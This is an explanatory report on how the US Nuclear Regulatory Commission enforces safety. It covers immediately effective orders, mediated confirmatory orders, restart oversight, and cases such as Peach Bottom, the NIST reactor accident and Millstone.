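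Under section 2.202, the backfit requirements don't apply to an action the licensee has consented to. This makes sense because the requirements protect licensees from costs the NRC can't justify, and a licensee that consents has decided to bear those costs. The exemption also gives the NRC a good reason to negotiate, since the agency can get broad management reforms without proving that each one is worth the money. The drawback is that the NRC and the licensee may never analyze whether the reforms are worth it. A licensee facing a fine or a long shutdown could agree to expensive measures that do little for safety.

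### Orders that take effect immediately

A licensee could delay an ordinary order for months or years by requesting a hearing. The NRC can prevent this by making the order immediately effective, so that it binds the licensee from the day it is issued and stays in force during the hearing. The agency has had this option since 1962, and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies act, expressly allows it.

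The NRC can make an order immediately effective if public health, safety or the public interest requires it. It can also do so if the violation, or the conduct that caused it, was willful, even when there is no urgent danger.

Staff must give their reasons in the order. The manual tells them to support a finding that the NRC no longer has reasonable assurance that the activity can continue without undue risk to the public. They also have to draft a sworn affidavit from someone who can testify to why the order can't wait. The manual warns that delaying the order weakens the case for urgency.

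The licensee must comply at once, but it can file a motion to set aside the order's immediate effect. It must file the motion by the time it files its answer, and argue, with specific reasons and evidence, that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" and not on adequate evidence. Staff have only five days to file any written reply, so they prepare the affidavit in advance. The presiding officer, an administrative judge or a licensing board, then decides whether the order should stay in force until the full hearing. The NRC generally aims for a decision within 15 days.

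The licensee must start the challenge and produce evidence (the "burden of going forward"). The staff must convince the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports the order and that the order needs to take effect immediately (the "burden of persuasion").

"Adequate evidence" is a low standard of proof. The NRC's *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders* (1990), which proposed the test, compares it to probable cause, the standard that US police must meet to arrest someone. Staff need reasonably trustworthy information that would lead a cautious person to believe that the charge is true or that the action is necessary. An affidavit from a knowledgeable NRC official can be enough, even if the official did not witness the events. Under the 1990 explanation, the presiding officer does not weigh the two sides' evidence against each other and must draw any inferences in the staff's favor.

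In 2005, a licensing board described the test a little more strictly, as requiring "reliable, probative, and substantial (but not preponderant) evidence". Staff still didn't have to show that their case was more likely right than wrong until the full hearing.

The presiding officer can't suspend the order at any time, even while considering the motion. A ruling that upholds immediate effect is the agency's final decision on that question. A ruling that sets it aside goes to the commissioners and has no effect until they act, so a licensee that wins its motion must still obey the order until then.

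The NRC can also delay the full hearing for good cause, for example so that the Department of Justice can complete a criminal investigation. The delay must be consistent with the rights of the licensee and anyone else affected.

These rules make sense when a reactor may be dangerous, since the NRC can't wait for a full hearing before shutting it down. They are harder to defend when the NRC bans an individual for past misconduct. The agency acknowledged in 1992 that a person might lose their job while the case was pending, but it held that public safety came first.

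### The David Geisen case and the 2015 rule

On January 4, 2006, the NRC issued an immediately effective order banning David Geisen, who had worked at the Davis-Besse plant, from the nuclear industry for five years. The NRC charged him with deliberately contributing to incomplete or inaccurate statements to the agency. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) describes what followed and explains the resulting rule.

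The Department of Justice prosecuted Geisen for making false statements, and a jury convicted him. The judge had told jurors they could convict if Geisen knew the statements were false or had acted with "deliberate ignorance", meaning roughly that he had chosen not to find out. The jury returned a general verdict, so nobody could tell which of the two it had found.

NRC staff argued that the conviction should stop Geisen from denying the same wrongdoing in the agency's own case. The licensing board disagreed because the NRC's Deliberate Misconduct Rule required actual knowledge, and the jury might have convicted him without finding that he had it. In August 2009, after the ban had been in force for more than three and a half of its five years, the board lifted it because staff had not proved that he had that knowledge. The commissioners upheld the decision in 2010.

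He never filed a motion to set aside the order's immediate effect. Even so, one of the judges, Michael Farrar, noted a problem with section 2.202, which seemed to require the person under the order to prove that the NRC lacked adequate evidence, normally within 20 days. Previous NRC statements had put the burden of persuasion on staff, but the regulation didn't make this clear.

In September 2010, the commissioners asked their lawyers to review the issues. The resulting rule, which took effect in November 2015, states explicitly that the staff has the burden of persuasion. It also confirmed that a presiding officer considering a motion to set aside an order's immediate effect can hear live witnesses, including under cross-examination. The parties can't use subpoenas or demand documents from each other at that stage. The NRC said these provisions clarified existing law rather than changing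 it.

The NRC had also proposed to add deliberate ignorance to the Deliberate Misconduct Rule. Five of the six commenters opposed this, including the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main trade group, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. They thought NRC staff would struggle to tell deliberate ignorance from carelessness. The NRC believed its definition was sound, but it dropped the idea because it would be difficult to prove what someone had privately believed. It also expected that evidence of deliberate ignorance would usually help to prove actual knowledge.

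The 2015 rule gives people a clearer way to challenge a weak order early. It would do little for someone in Geisen's position if staff had enough evidence to justify an order but not enough to win the full hearing, because that person would still have to serve the ban until the hearing was over.

### Peach Bottom, 1987 to 1989

The NRC can use an immediately effective suspension to shut down a large company's reactors, as it did at Peach Bottom in 1987. Philadelphia Electric Company ran two working reactors at the plant, Units 2 and 3. On March 24, the NRC's regional office received a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room. A week later, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

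The NRC had responded to earlier signs of trouble, but this had not fixed the problem. In June 1985 an NRC inspector saw a reactor operator who appeared to be asleep or otherwise inattentive. A year later, the NRC criticized the plant's managers for complacency about procedures and fined the company over operators' errors. It had already issued three fines for violations that involved staff errors. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency's top staff official also wrote to the company's chairman about the pattern.

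Investigators quickly confirmed the tip. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) lists the order's main findings. Control room staff, including supervisors, had at times slept or been inattentive on various shifts over at least the previous five months, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Shift managers and more senior plant managers either knew and condoned it or should have known. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988), a later paper to the commissioners, adds that staff had played video games and sometimes left the control room area unattended.

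The managers' role was central to the NRC's case. If one operator had fallen asleep, the company could have disciplined them. But the NRC concluded that it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely.

The order gave the company 36 hours to shut down Unit 3. Unit 2 was already shut down for refueling and had to stay that way. The company had to explain how it would follow the rules while the reactors were idle. Before proposing to restart either one, it also had to give the NRC a detailed plan for running the plant safely. The order took effect as soon as it was issued. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission gives its title as "Order Suspending Power Operation and Order to Show Cause", because the NRC still combined suspension orders with orders to show cause at the time.

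The NRC acted more than eight months before its investigators delivered their report in December 1987. The staff eventually concluded that the inattention had been pervasive and had lasted for an extended period, which confirmed the early evidence.

The company submitted its first recovery plan in August 1987. It blamed poor leadership at the plant, slow training of replacement operators, an outdated plant culture and corporate managers who had been slow to see how bad things were. NRC staff put their review on hold in October because they thought the plan did not address the company's inability to find its own problems and did not connect its proposed actions to the causes.

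The company then reorganized its nuclear business and began submitting a new plan in November. Its chairman and its president retired in March 1988. The company revised the plan again in April, partly in response to recommendations from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that evaluates plants. The NRC accepted the plan in October 1988, about 18 months after the order.

In August 1988 the NRC separately proposed a $1.25 million fine against the company and planned fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 current or former operators. These were its first civil penalties against individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. NRC staff had considered revoking the operators' licenses but decided against it because the operators had been retrained and had been candid about their actions, and because managers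 were largely responsible for the culture. Staff also thought keeping some experienced operators would be safer.

On April 17, 1989, after inspections of the company's progress, the commissioners voted 3–0 to let the plant restart. One commissioner was abroad, and another abstained because he had once served on the company's board. The NRC relaxed its order in stages, although the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the vote lifted it. On April 26 the NRC allowed Unit 2 to run at up to 35 percent of full power (NRC, *Modification of Requirements of Order*, 1989), and it later raised the limit, eventually to full power. In November 1989, inspectors were still checking whether Unit 3 was ready.

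The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including plant modifications, replacement electricity and its share of the fine. The fine made up at most half a percent of that. Even so, NRC staff thought the fine was worth adding, to warn other companies what could happen if senior managers failed to notice such problems.

The order achieved what earlier fines and warnings had not. By March 1989, the company had replaced managers from the shift level up to the chief executive, about half of them with outsiders, and had started to promote people for performance instead of seniority. It is hard to credit the order alone, because the industry institute was also pressing for change and the company was losing money every day the reactors stood idle. But the order kept them idle until the company satisfied the NRC.

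*Nuclear Regulation* (1989), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the NRC's handling of the restart appeared reasonable. It also recommended that the NRC set criteria for future restarts, and the NRC did so in March 1990.

The NRC has not always been so severe about sleeping on duty. In 2008 it gave Peach Bottom a white finding because security officers had been inattentive. It did not fine Exelon, which by then ran the plant, or order either reactor to shut down. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* mocked this as a lighter punishment than a library fine. But the group acknowledged that the 1987 case was different because operators had made a practice of sleeping on duty and managers had tolerated it.

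### What outsiders can ask for

Under 10 CFR 2.206, anyone can petition the NRC to issue an order modifying, suspending or revoking a license, or to take other action. The petitioner must specify the action they want and give the facts behind the request. The director of the relevant NRC office then either starts a case or explains in writing why not.

The regulation requires the director to answer a petition within a "reasonable time" but sets no fixed deadline. If the director refuses, petitioners have few options. They can't appeal to the commissioners, who can choose to review a refusal within 25 days, but only to decide whether the refusal was an abuse of discretion. Federal courts rarely help either, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, and lower courts have applied this to the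 NRC's refusals.

Outsiders face a different obstacle when the NRC issues an order they consider too weak. The leading case, *Bellotti v. NRC* (1983), concerned the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. The NRC had fined Pilgrim's operator, Boston Edison, and ordered it to prepare a plan for improving its management. Francis Bellotti, the state's attorney general, asked for a hearing on whether the improvements would go far enough.

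The NRC refused because it had limited the hearing to whether the order should stand as written, and Bellotti objected only to the lack of stricter terms. A federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the NRC could define the hearing this narrowly. The court reasoned that people could still get a hearing when the NRC proposed something that might make a plant less safe, and that anyone who wanted stricter terms could file a petition under section 2.206.

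In practice, a licensee can get a hearing by arguing that an order is too strict, but its neighbors can't get one by arguing that it is too lenient. For example, someone who thought the 2012 order on containment vents should also have required radiation filters would have no right to a hearing on that. A petition is a poor substitute because the office that decides on it may be the one that chose the order's terms.

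The NRC had explained its position in a 1980 case about the Marble Hill plant in Indiana. It wanted to spend its enforcement resources on inspections and engineering rather than legal proceedings, and it wanted licensees to accept orders without contesting them. A licensee would have less reason to accept an order if doing so exposed it to a hearing that might lead to harsher terms.

That is a reasonable argument for routine cases, where a hearing could cost more than the issue is worth. It is weaker for an order like Peach Bottom's, where the reactors were already idle and the NRC spent two years deciding what the company had to do. According to the GAO's *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed*, the NRC and the company held nine meetings to take public comments on the restart. In December 1987, the NRC also offered a hearing on proposed license amendments, a month after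 the company had applied for amendments to reflect its reorganization. Residents could only comment at the public meetings, whereas in a hearing they could have presented evidence and obtained a ruling.

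## Negotiating an agreed order in mediation

The NRC can also negotiate binding terms with a licensee through alternative dispute resolution (ADR). NRC officials and the licensee try to agree on a settlement with the help of a mediator, a trained, neutral person who cannot decide the case. If they succeed, the NRC issues the terms as a confirmatory order. The Administrative Dispute Resolution Act of 1996 provides the legal framework. Taking part is voluntary, and either side can stop at any time.

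The NRC said in a press release on a 2022 settlement that it normally offers mediation. It can also reach an agreed order without mediation, as it did at Davis-Besse in 2004.

### Which cases qualify

The NRC's *Enforcement Manual* (2024) allows staff to offer mediation after the agency's Office of Investigations has finished investigating suspected willful violations or suspected retaliation (which the NRC calls "discrimination") against employees who raise safety concerns. Staff can also offer it for serious non-willful violations that could lead to a fine.

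Non-willful violations that go through the Reactor Oversight Process don't normally qualify for mediation unless a wrongdoing investigation uncovered them. A white finding about a broken diesel generator, for example, would stay in the Oversight Process. Since most violations at operating reactors go through that process, an operator is more likely to reach mediation because someone acted willfully than because equipment failed.

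The NRC can also refuse to mediate a case that would otherwise qualify. The manual gives three examples: the Department of Justice is heavily involved, the NRC could not make the resulting order public, or the case is so egregious that a settlement would not serve the public interest. The manual doesn't define "egregious", but staff need the Office of Enforcement director's approval to refuse and are supposed to record the reason.

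### From the offer to the order

Staff can offer mediation at three points:

1. **Before the NRC decides on a sanction.** The licensee receives a "choice letter" offering either mediation or a predecisional enforcement conference, a meeting at which it can respond to the apparent violations.
2. **With the first sanction.** This may be a notice of violation, a proposed fine or an order.
3. **With an order imposing a fine.** The licensee can try mediation before it asks for a hearing.

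The two sides get at most two attempts to settle the same issue. If they fail, the ordinary process resumes. The 2024 chapter on ADR sets no deadline in days for reaching a settlement.

About 10 to 14 days before the first session, NRC staff meet to plan their strategy. They discuss what the licensee probably wants and write down the least that the NRC would accept. If the lead negotiator later wants to settle for something different, the director of the Office of Enforcement must agree. The director normally leads the negotiation in discrimination cases. In other cases, the director, a regional administrator or the head of a technical office can lead. The licensee is supposed to send senior managers with the authority to make a deal.

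At the session, each side gives a presentation, and then the mediator often meets privately with each. The two sides can settle whether a violation occurred, what the licensee will do about it and what sanction the NRC will impose. According to the manual's guidance for staff, however, the purpose is to resolve the issue, not to dispute the facts. If the talks go well, both sides sign an agreement in principle at the end of the session.

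The Act keeps confidential what a party tells the mediator in private, but not what the two sides say or give to each other. They can sign a separate contract to keep those exchanges confidential, but it doesn't bind anyone else or protect documents from a request under the Freedom of Information Act. A document that existed before the mediation doesn't become confidential just because someone used it there.

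Staff then turn the agreement in principle into a confirmatory order. The licensee signs a form consenting to the order and waiving a hearing. The NRC normally publishes the choice letter, the agreement to mediate, the signed waiver and the final order, but not its strategy sheet, the drafts or the agreement in principle.

The manual advises staff to draft terms that an inspector can check, with a clear deadline for each action and a named person or group responsible. They should avoid words like "approximately" and explain vague ones like "adequate". If the NRC wants a particular result, the order should require it, so that the licensee can't spend its time on further evaluations first. Staff should also include any completed repairs that they want to remain binding.

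### What each side gives and gets

The licensee usually gets a smaller fine or none, and can often avoid a formal citation. It also knows for certain what the NRC will demand and has some influence over it. In return, it gives up its right to contest the order and turns its promises into requirements.

The NRC gives up some or all of the punishment it could have imposed in exchange for terms that bind immediately, without a hearing, and that can go beyond the violation. Since the licensee consents, the agency doesn't have to justify those extra terms under the backfit rule.

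In its notice of the July 2026 manual change, the NRC states an interest in getting broader corrective action through mediation than through ordinary enforcement. This gives negotiators a useful standard, because a licensee has to fix its violations anyway, and an offer to fix them shouldn't be enough to earn a waived fine. But a stated interest is weaker than a minimum that every settlement must meet.

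### The NIST reactor accident

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, runs a 20-megawatt research reactor in Gaithersburg, Maryland. Scientists use its neutrons to study materials. The NRC's *Confirmatory Order Modifying License of National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2022) recounts how NIST damaged the reactor's fuel and what it agreed to do afterwards.

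On January 4, 2021, during a refueling outage, operators moved fuel elements in the core. Each element has to latch into place so that the flow of coolant can't lift it. Video showed that one element latched at first, but operators probably knocked it loose when they checked its height. A later shift improperly performed the rotation check that should have caught this.

Operators started the reactor on February 3. It shut down automatically when instruments detected high radiation in the exhaust stack. The loose element had risen three or four inches and tilted out of position, and part of it had overheated and melted. Six workers had radioactive contamination on the outside of their bodies or clothing. The measured release was a small fraction of the level that calls for an emergency declaration.

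After an inspection that lasted 13 months, the NRC listed seven apparent violations. NIST had found and reported five of them itself.

- The metal cladding around the fuel exceeded its safety limit of 842°F.
- NIST ran the reactor with a fuel element out of position.
- The fuel-handling procedure lacked the information needed to make sure that elements were latched.
- The startup procedure told operators to watch for abnormal instrument readings but gave no guidance on how to do so.
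- Poor emergency procedures delayed the response, though it still met the time limit.
- Operators did not properly carry out any of the latch checks that the technical specifications allowed.
- NIST changed its refueling tools without seeking a license amendment, and the new dimensions made it impossible to verify latching reliably.

The NRC sent NIST a choice letter on March 16, 2022, and NIST chose mediation. Cornell University's Scheinman Institute on Conflict Resolution arranged a professional mediator. The two sides met for a full day on May 10, held two shorter virtual meetings, and signed an agreement in principle on June 3. NIST signed its consent and hearing waiver on July 21, and the order took effect on August 1.

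NIST conceded that all seven were violations, and both sides agreed that the violations would normally rate Severity Level I, the most severe. The NRC would normally have proposed a fine of up to $432,000. It reduced this to zero because of the corrective actions NIST had taken and promised, and it did not issue a notice of violation. The order will still count as an escalated enforcement action if NIST commits another violation.

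The order has dozens of terms. These are the main ones:

| Subject | What NIST had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Tell all staff how it would improve safety culture, after the NRC reviewed the draft | 3 months after the order |
| Safety culture | Hire an outside consultant to assess it three times | Hire within 6 months; later assessments at intervals of up to 12 months |
| Safety programs | Hire outside experts to assess training, procedures, safety committees and problem-solving | Hire within 12 months |
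| Corrective action | Set up a three-level system for tracking and fixing problems | In stages, from October 2022 to March 2023 |
| Employee concerns | Create a formal program, including for anonymous concerns | 6 months |
| Training | Train all licensed operators in fuel loading and latch checks | Before restart |
| Procedures | Bring all operating procedures up to an industry standard | 30 months |
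| Openness | Present the accident and the NRC's findings at a public conference | 12 months |
| Latching | Assess ways to rely less on manual steps to make sure fuel is latched | 3 months |
| Instruments | Install monitoring that warns operators early of mechanical problems | 6 months after a return to round-the-clock operation at full power |

A notice of violation would not normally have required three outside assessments or a public talk about the accident. The settlement therefore met the standard that the NRC later wrote into its manual.

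The NRC had leverage beyond the fine. Because the fuel had exceeded a safety limit, NIST needed the agency's permission to restart the reactor whether or not it settled. NIST had requested it in October 2021, seven months before the mediation. The NRC wrote in its cover letter to the order, *National Institute of Standards and Technology, Center for Neutron Research* (2022), that the order would inform its restart decision but would not be the only basis for it.

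### How NIST has complied since 2022

The first results were mostly good. The NRC's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2023), an inspection report for August to December 2022, lists no violations. Before the accident, operators had checked latching partly by feel. Now they measured the latch's position with a tool, and an independent check on video followed.

Staff habits were slower to change. Inspectors watching refueling training in September 2022 noticed that some staff on several crews did not always follow the rule on keeping to written procedures. Managers reinforced the rule, and inspectors saw operators following it in later sessions. One crew also found a mistake in a procedure but did not pass it on, so the next morning's crew had to work it out again.

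By mid-2023, NIST considered its startup training, employee rewards and problem-tracking system complete but was still rewriting procedures, according to a status update published by TRTR (2023), an association of research reactor operators. The outside consultant finished the third safety culture assessment in May 2025. In the letter sending it to the NRC, *Third Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment Report*, Adams (2025) reports 19 strengths or positive observations and 14 areas that needed improvement or attention.

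For 2023 to 2025, TRTR's *Facility Inspection Reports* list one violation at the NIST reactor. Some senior operators had done licensed work without meeting all the requirements for keeping their qualifications current. The violation was minor enough that the NRC did not formally cite it, but it concerned operator training, one of the main subjects of the order.

This fairly clean record is hard to interpret because the reactor has run so little. NIST restarted it at low power in 2023 but found that debris from the damaged fuel remained, and later shut it down for a second cleanup. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the National Institute of Standards and Technology Center* (2026), the reactor had not operated for scientific experiments since late 2020. As of March 2026, NIST planned to resume experiments that summer. The six-month deadline for the new instrument monitoring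 had not started to run, because it depends on a return to regular operation.

Staffing remains the biggest weakness. In March 2026 briefing slides, published together with Vanek's *NIST Facilities and Boulder Campus Wildfire Preparedness* (2026), the center's director, James Adams, warned that the number of licensed operators had reached "critically low levels". If enough trainees passed their exams, NIST would have just enough operators to run the reactor around the clock. One reason for the shortage is that operators can earn more elsewhere than the government pay scale allows, and a reactor license can't change that scale.

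The order could have been tougher on staffing. Its background section mentions NIST's plan to add a fifth shift of operators to free up time for training and maintenance. But the section that modifies the license requires only that NIST send the NRC a timeline for dealing with its staffing problems. In March 2026, the fifth shift was still part of the hiring plan.

### Settlements at Oyster Creek, Quad Cities and Oak Ridge

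Mediation doesn't always eliminate the fine. In January 2022, Holtec, which is dismantling the closed Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, accepted a confirmatory order that included a $50,000 penalty. The NRC had less leverage there in one respect, because Holtec didn't need permission to restart a reactor it was dismantling.

In the 2025 Quad Cities settlement, by contrast, the NRC waived any fine, as it had for NIST.

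A more recent case involved TRISO-X, a company building a nuclear fuel plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In March 2026, NRC inspectors found an apparent violation involving welds in a building's stabilizing frame. According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC order makes TRISO-X weld corrective actions binding at Oak Ridge site* (2026), the two sides held mediation sessions in July and August, and the NRC issued a confirmatory order on October 21. TRISO-X avoided a fine and a notice of violation but had to carry out a weld demonstration within 30 days. An inspector can check a term like that more easily than an improvement in safety culture.

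At both NIST and TRISO-X, about 12 weeks passed between the first session and the order. That is longer than a confirmatory action letter takes but shorter than a contested hearing.

### Is a settlement too lenient?

One objection is that the NRC gives up a real punishment in return for promises. If licensees expect to negotiate fines away, they may take less care to avoid violations.

The objection is weaker once the promises are in an order, because NIST can be fined for breaking the order's terms and anyone who willfully breaks them can be criminally prosecuted. The fine would also have been a weak punishment, since it would mostly have moved public money from one part of the government to another, and NIST had already lost years of research to the accident. The settlement was expensive too. The National Academies list an expanded safety program and compliance among the reasons the center's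 costs have risen faster than inflation.

However, a binding term may not require much. NIST can reject a consultant's recommendation if it explains why. The order required NIST to assess ways to make latching less dependent on manual steps, but did not require it to adopt any. NIST also had to design a system that shuts off carbon dioxide automatically after certain emergency shutdowns, but it could skip installing the system if it justified this with an engineering analysis.

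The reasons for this flexibility are that the NRC couldn't know in advance what the consultants would recommend, and that forcing NIST to follow bad advice could make the reactor less safe. Still, the manual warns staff about terms that let a licensee keep evaluating a problem when the NRC wants a particular result. When a settlement waives a large fine, the NRC should be able to point to specific changes it got in return, not just studies.

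The NIST settlement was probably better for safety than a $432,000 fine and an ordinary notice. But the NRC may not have needed to waive the whole fine to get it, since NIST also needed permission to restart.

### Who is left out of the room

A second objection is that mediation excludes the public. In its choice letter, the NRC (2022) told NIST that the public could observe a predecisional enforcement conference and that it would announce the conference in a press release. By choosing mediation, NIST avoided having to explain the accident in public at that stage.

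People who report retaliation lose more when a case goes to mediation. A conference about discrimination is usually closed to the public, but the employee who complained can attend with up to two representatives and comment on the company's account, and the NRC pays the employee's travel costs. The employee does not take part in the mediation. An NRC specialist tries to contact them beforehand to ask what corrective actions they would like, but warns that the agency may not be able to get them.

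The NRC's best defense of private mediation is that the resulting order is public. Anyone can read the NIST order and check its deadlines. Private talks may also make it easier for managers to admit weaknesses, although the Act protects only what they tell the mediator in private.

But publication comes too late for outsiders to influence the terms. Anyone harmed by the NIST order had 30 days to request a hearing, and the only question at that hearing would have been whether the order should stand. As the *Bellotti* case established, such a hearing doesn't help someone who thinks an order is too weak.

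The NRC could publish a proposed settlement for comment before making it final. Licensees might be less willing to settle if public pressure could lead to harsher terms. A comment period would be a bad idea when a reactor needs urgent protective measures, but it needn't cause much delay in other cases. Eight weeks passed between NIST's agreement in principle and the order, and almost nine between TRISO-X's last mediation session and its order. Either gap was long enough for a 30-day comment period.

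## Checking the work and lifting the conditions

Once a licensee reports that it has finished the promised or ordered work, the NRC must decide how closely to check that work and when to lift the conditions. Inspectors do most of the checking. Resident inspectors work at the plant full time, and the GAO describes the routine "baseline" inspections at every plant as almost continuous. When the NRC learns of a performance problem, it adds broader supplemental inspections.

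This constant presence helps the NRC check conditions about conduct. A licensee can prove with a document that it has rewritten a procedure, but an inspector has to watch operators at work to know whether they follow it.

### Closing a confirmatory action letter

The NRC's 2024 Enforcement Manual lets staff decide case by case whether to inspect before they close a confirmatory action letter. For a simple repair, they can rely on the licensee's written confirmation. Every office that helped develop the letter must review the licensee's submissions and agree to the closure. If the technical issues are complex, staff may also write a formal evaluation and include it in an inspection report.

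The office that issued the CAL then closes it in writing, but staff can first tell the licensee by phone that the reactor may restart. This spares the licensee an expensive wait for the letter, though the reactor may be running before the public can read why the NRC was satisfied.

Closing a CAL can take a lot of work. In August 2017, Entergy, which by then ran the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, agreed in a CAL to actions to improve the plant's performance. The NRC later closed the letter and moved Pilgrim from Column 4 to Column 1 of the Action Matrix, its five-column scale of plant performance, where Column 1 is best. Entergy's *Pilgrim Nuclear Power Station Returned to Normal Regulatory Oversight* mentions thousands of hours of extra reviews and inspections over two years.

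### The oversight panel and the restart checklist

When serious problems cause a long reactor shutdown, the NRC can replace its routine oversight with oversight by a special panel. Manual Chapter 0350, *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023), sets out the procedure. The NRC still listed that version as current in August 2026.

A plant in Column 5, "unacceptable performance", goes under the panel process. In other cases, such as when a plant is in Column 4, has had a significant accident, or is being kept shut by a confirmatory action letter or order, the NRC's regional administrator decides whether to use a panel, with the agreement of the head of the reactor office at headquarters. The administrator considers how well the licensee understands its own problems. A licensee that has found the causes and has a sensible plan may stay under routine oversight. A panel is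 more likely if the licensee is still discovering what is wrong.

A senior regional manager usually chairs the panel, with a vice chair from headquarters. Other members include the senior resident inspector and the headquarters project manager for the plant. At least one headquarters member must take part in any decision, so the regional staff who oversaw the plant as it declined can't judge its recovery alone.

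The panel's main tool is the restart checklist. For each issue, the checklist shows who is responsible at the NRC and at the licensee, how far the repairs have got, and which inspection report supports closing the item. A separate document explains what the NRC needs to see before it accepts that the licensee has resolved the issue. An issue belongs on the checklist if it meets any of these criteria:

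- It has at least white risk significance, even if it has nothing to do with the original shutdown.
- It led to a cited violation.
- It left the licensee unable to run the plant in line with its design and license.
- The NRC must approve a licensing change before restart.
- It makes the NRC doubt that the licensee can operate without undue risk, for instance because staff keep ignoring procedures.
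- It shows that managers failed to stop an earlier serious problem from recurring.
- It is a corrective action, or a condition in a CAL or order, that the licensee must complete before restart.

Staff are supposed to seek the licensee's agreement on the list, but the panel's chair can add items during the shutdown as inspectors find new problems. Adding items is reasonable when nobody knows the full extent of the problems at the start, but it makes the restart date hard to predict.

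The panel also reviews an outside evaluation of the plant's safety culture, which the licensee must arrange, and may conduct its own evaluation. Before restart, it holds a public meeting near the site. It then sends a written recommendation to the regional administrator, who normally decides with the agreement of two senior headquarters officials. If an order is keeping the plant shut, the commissioners may have to approve the restart.

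The panel typically stays in place for one or two quarters after restart. Some fixes can only prove themselves in a running plant, so the panel checks at least quarterly whether the old problems are coming back. Before it disbands, the licensee must have:

- an effective long-range improvement program
- a working system for correcting problems
- a record of safe operation and improving performance
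- adequate controls over whatever caused the shutdown

The NRC's final letter to the licensee must state the status of every condition in the CAL or order, including any that remain in effect. This should make it harder for staff to lose track of unfinished work.

The NRC used this process at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, which was idle from 2011 to 2013. A river flood and an electrical fire hit the plant in 2011, and the NRC issued successive CALs as more problems were found. Chapter 0350 reprints the Fort Calhoun panel's charter as a model. The charter told the panel to develop the restart checklist, track the CAL items and recommend changes to them, and record each technical issue resolved before restart. In 2018 the NRC revised the chapter to incorporate lessons from the panel, as it had in 2005 after the Davis-Besse restart.

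### Outside engineers at Millstone

A licensee with a poor enough record may have to pay someone else to check its work. In 1996 the NRC required this at Millstone in Connecticut, where Northeast Nuclear Energy Company had three reactors, all already shut down. Unit 1 had stopped for refueling in November 1995, and the company had taken Units 2 and 3 out of service early in 1996 after finding safety equipment it could not rely on.

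In June 1996, the NRC put the plant in the watch-list category for reactors that should stay shut until the licensee showed substantial improvement. After that, only the commissioners could authorize a restart (NRC, 1998). That November, the agency set up a Special Projects Office to handle all the licensing and inspection work needed for a restart decision (NRC, 1997).

The reactors no longer reliably matched the documents that described how they should be built and run. The company began a large review to find and fix the mismatches. On August 14, 1996, the NRC issued a confirmatory order requiring the company to hire independent engineers to verify the results. The NRC had to approve the engineers' qualifications and independence, and the engineers had to send their findings to the NRC and the company at the same time (NRC, 1996), which kept the company from softening the findings before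 the NRC saw them.

*Remaining Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 3* (Callan, 1998) describes how this worked at the first reactor to restart. NRC staff interviewed the outside firm's engineers and approved its audit plan. A Connecticut advisory council chose 11 of the 15 plant systems for the firm to examine in detail, and NRC staff chose the rest. The firm posted each discrepancy online within about two days. *Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 2* (Travers, 1999) describes a similar process at Unit 2 with a different firm.

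| | Unit 3 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside firm | Sargent & Lundy | Parsons |
| Firm's work, in engineering hours | About 160,000 | About 223,500 |
| NRC inspection hours | About 12,000 | About 9,500 |
| Systems examined in detail | 15 of 88 | 11 of 63 |
| Discrepancies that would affect a safety system's function | 0 | 0 |
| Lesser departures from the design or license | 22 | 75 |
| Minor errors, such as drawing mistakes | 580 by May 1998 | 521 |

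The two firms together put in about 190 years of full-time work, almost 18 hours for every hour the NRC spent on inspection. The NRC could not have spared that many people for one plant.

Even so, most systems did not get the detailed examination. Callan accepted that the others probably had similar discrepancies but expected those to be minor too. That was a fair inference because the NRC and the state chose the sample. If the company had chosen it, the result would have been much weaker evidence about the rest of the plant.

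Travers gave two main reasons for the higher count at Unit 2. The reactor was older, with less clearly defined design documents, and about 20 of the 75 discrepancies were in areas the company had already marked as problematic but was still examining. The second reason suggests the company called its own review complete too soon.

Unit 3 restarted on June 30, 1998, about 27 months after it shut down. NRC staff took the case for Unit 2 to the commissioners in April 1999. The company decided to close Unit 1 permanently for economic reasons, so the NRC no longer required verification there. The NRC also imposed a fine of $2.1 million, then a record, but the repairs and lost revenue cost far more. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) reports that the repairs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities.

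### Overseeing how Millstone treated its workers

Many of Millstone's problems had gone unreported because workers feared retaliation. The NRC was receiving an average of 42 allegations a year about the plant, a sign that employees did not trust the company to deal with their concerns. The agency responded on October 24, 1996, with a second order, the *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight*.

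The company had 60 days to submit a plan for resolving employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and 30 days to propose an outside organization to oversee the plan. That organization would audit investigations, survey employees and report to the NRC and the company at least quarterly. The company had to answer each of the organization's recommendations. If a worker brought the organization a safety concern but refused to go to the company or the NRC, the organization had to pass the concern to the NRC and protect the worker's identity.

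To count as independent, the organization could not include anyone directly involved in the Millstone activities it would oversee. The NRC approved Little Harbor Consultants, whose contract also barred it from working at any Northeast Utilities facility for 12 months after the order closed, so that it had no reason to write flattering reports in the hope of more business.

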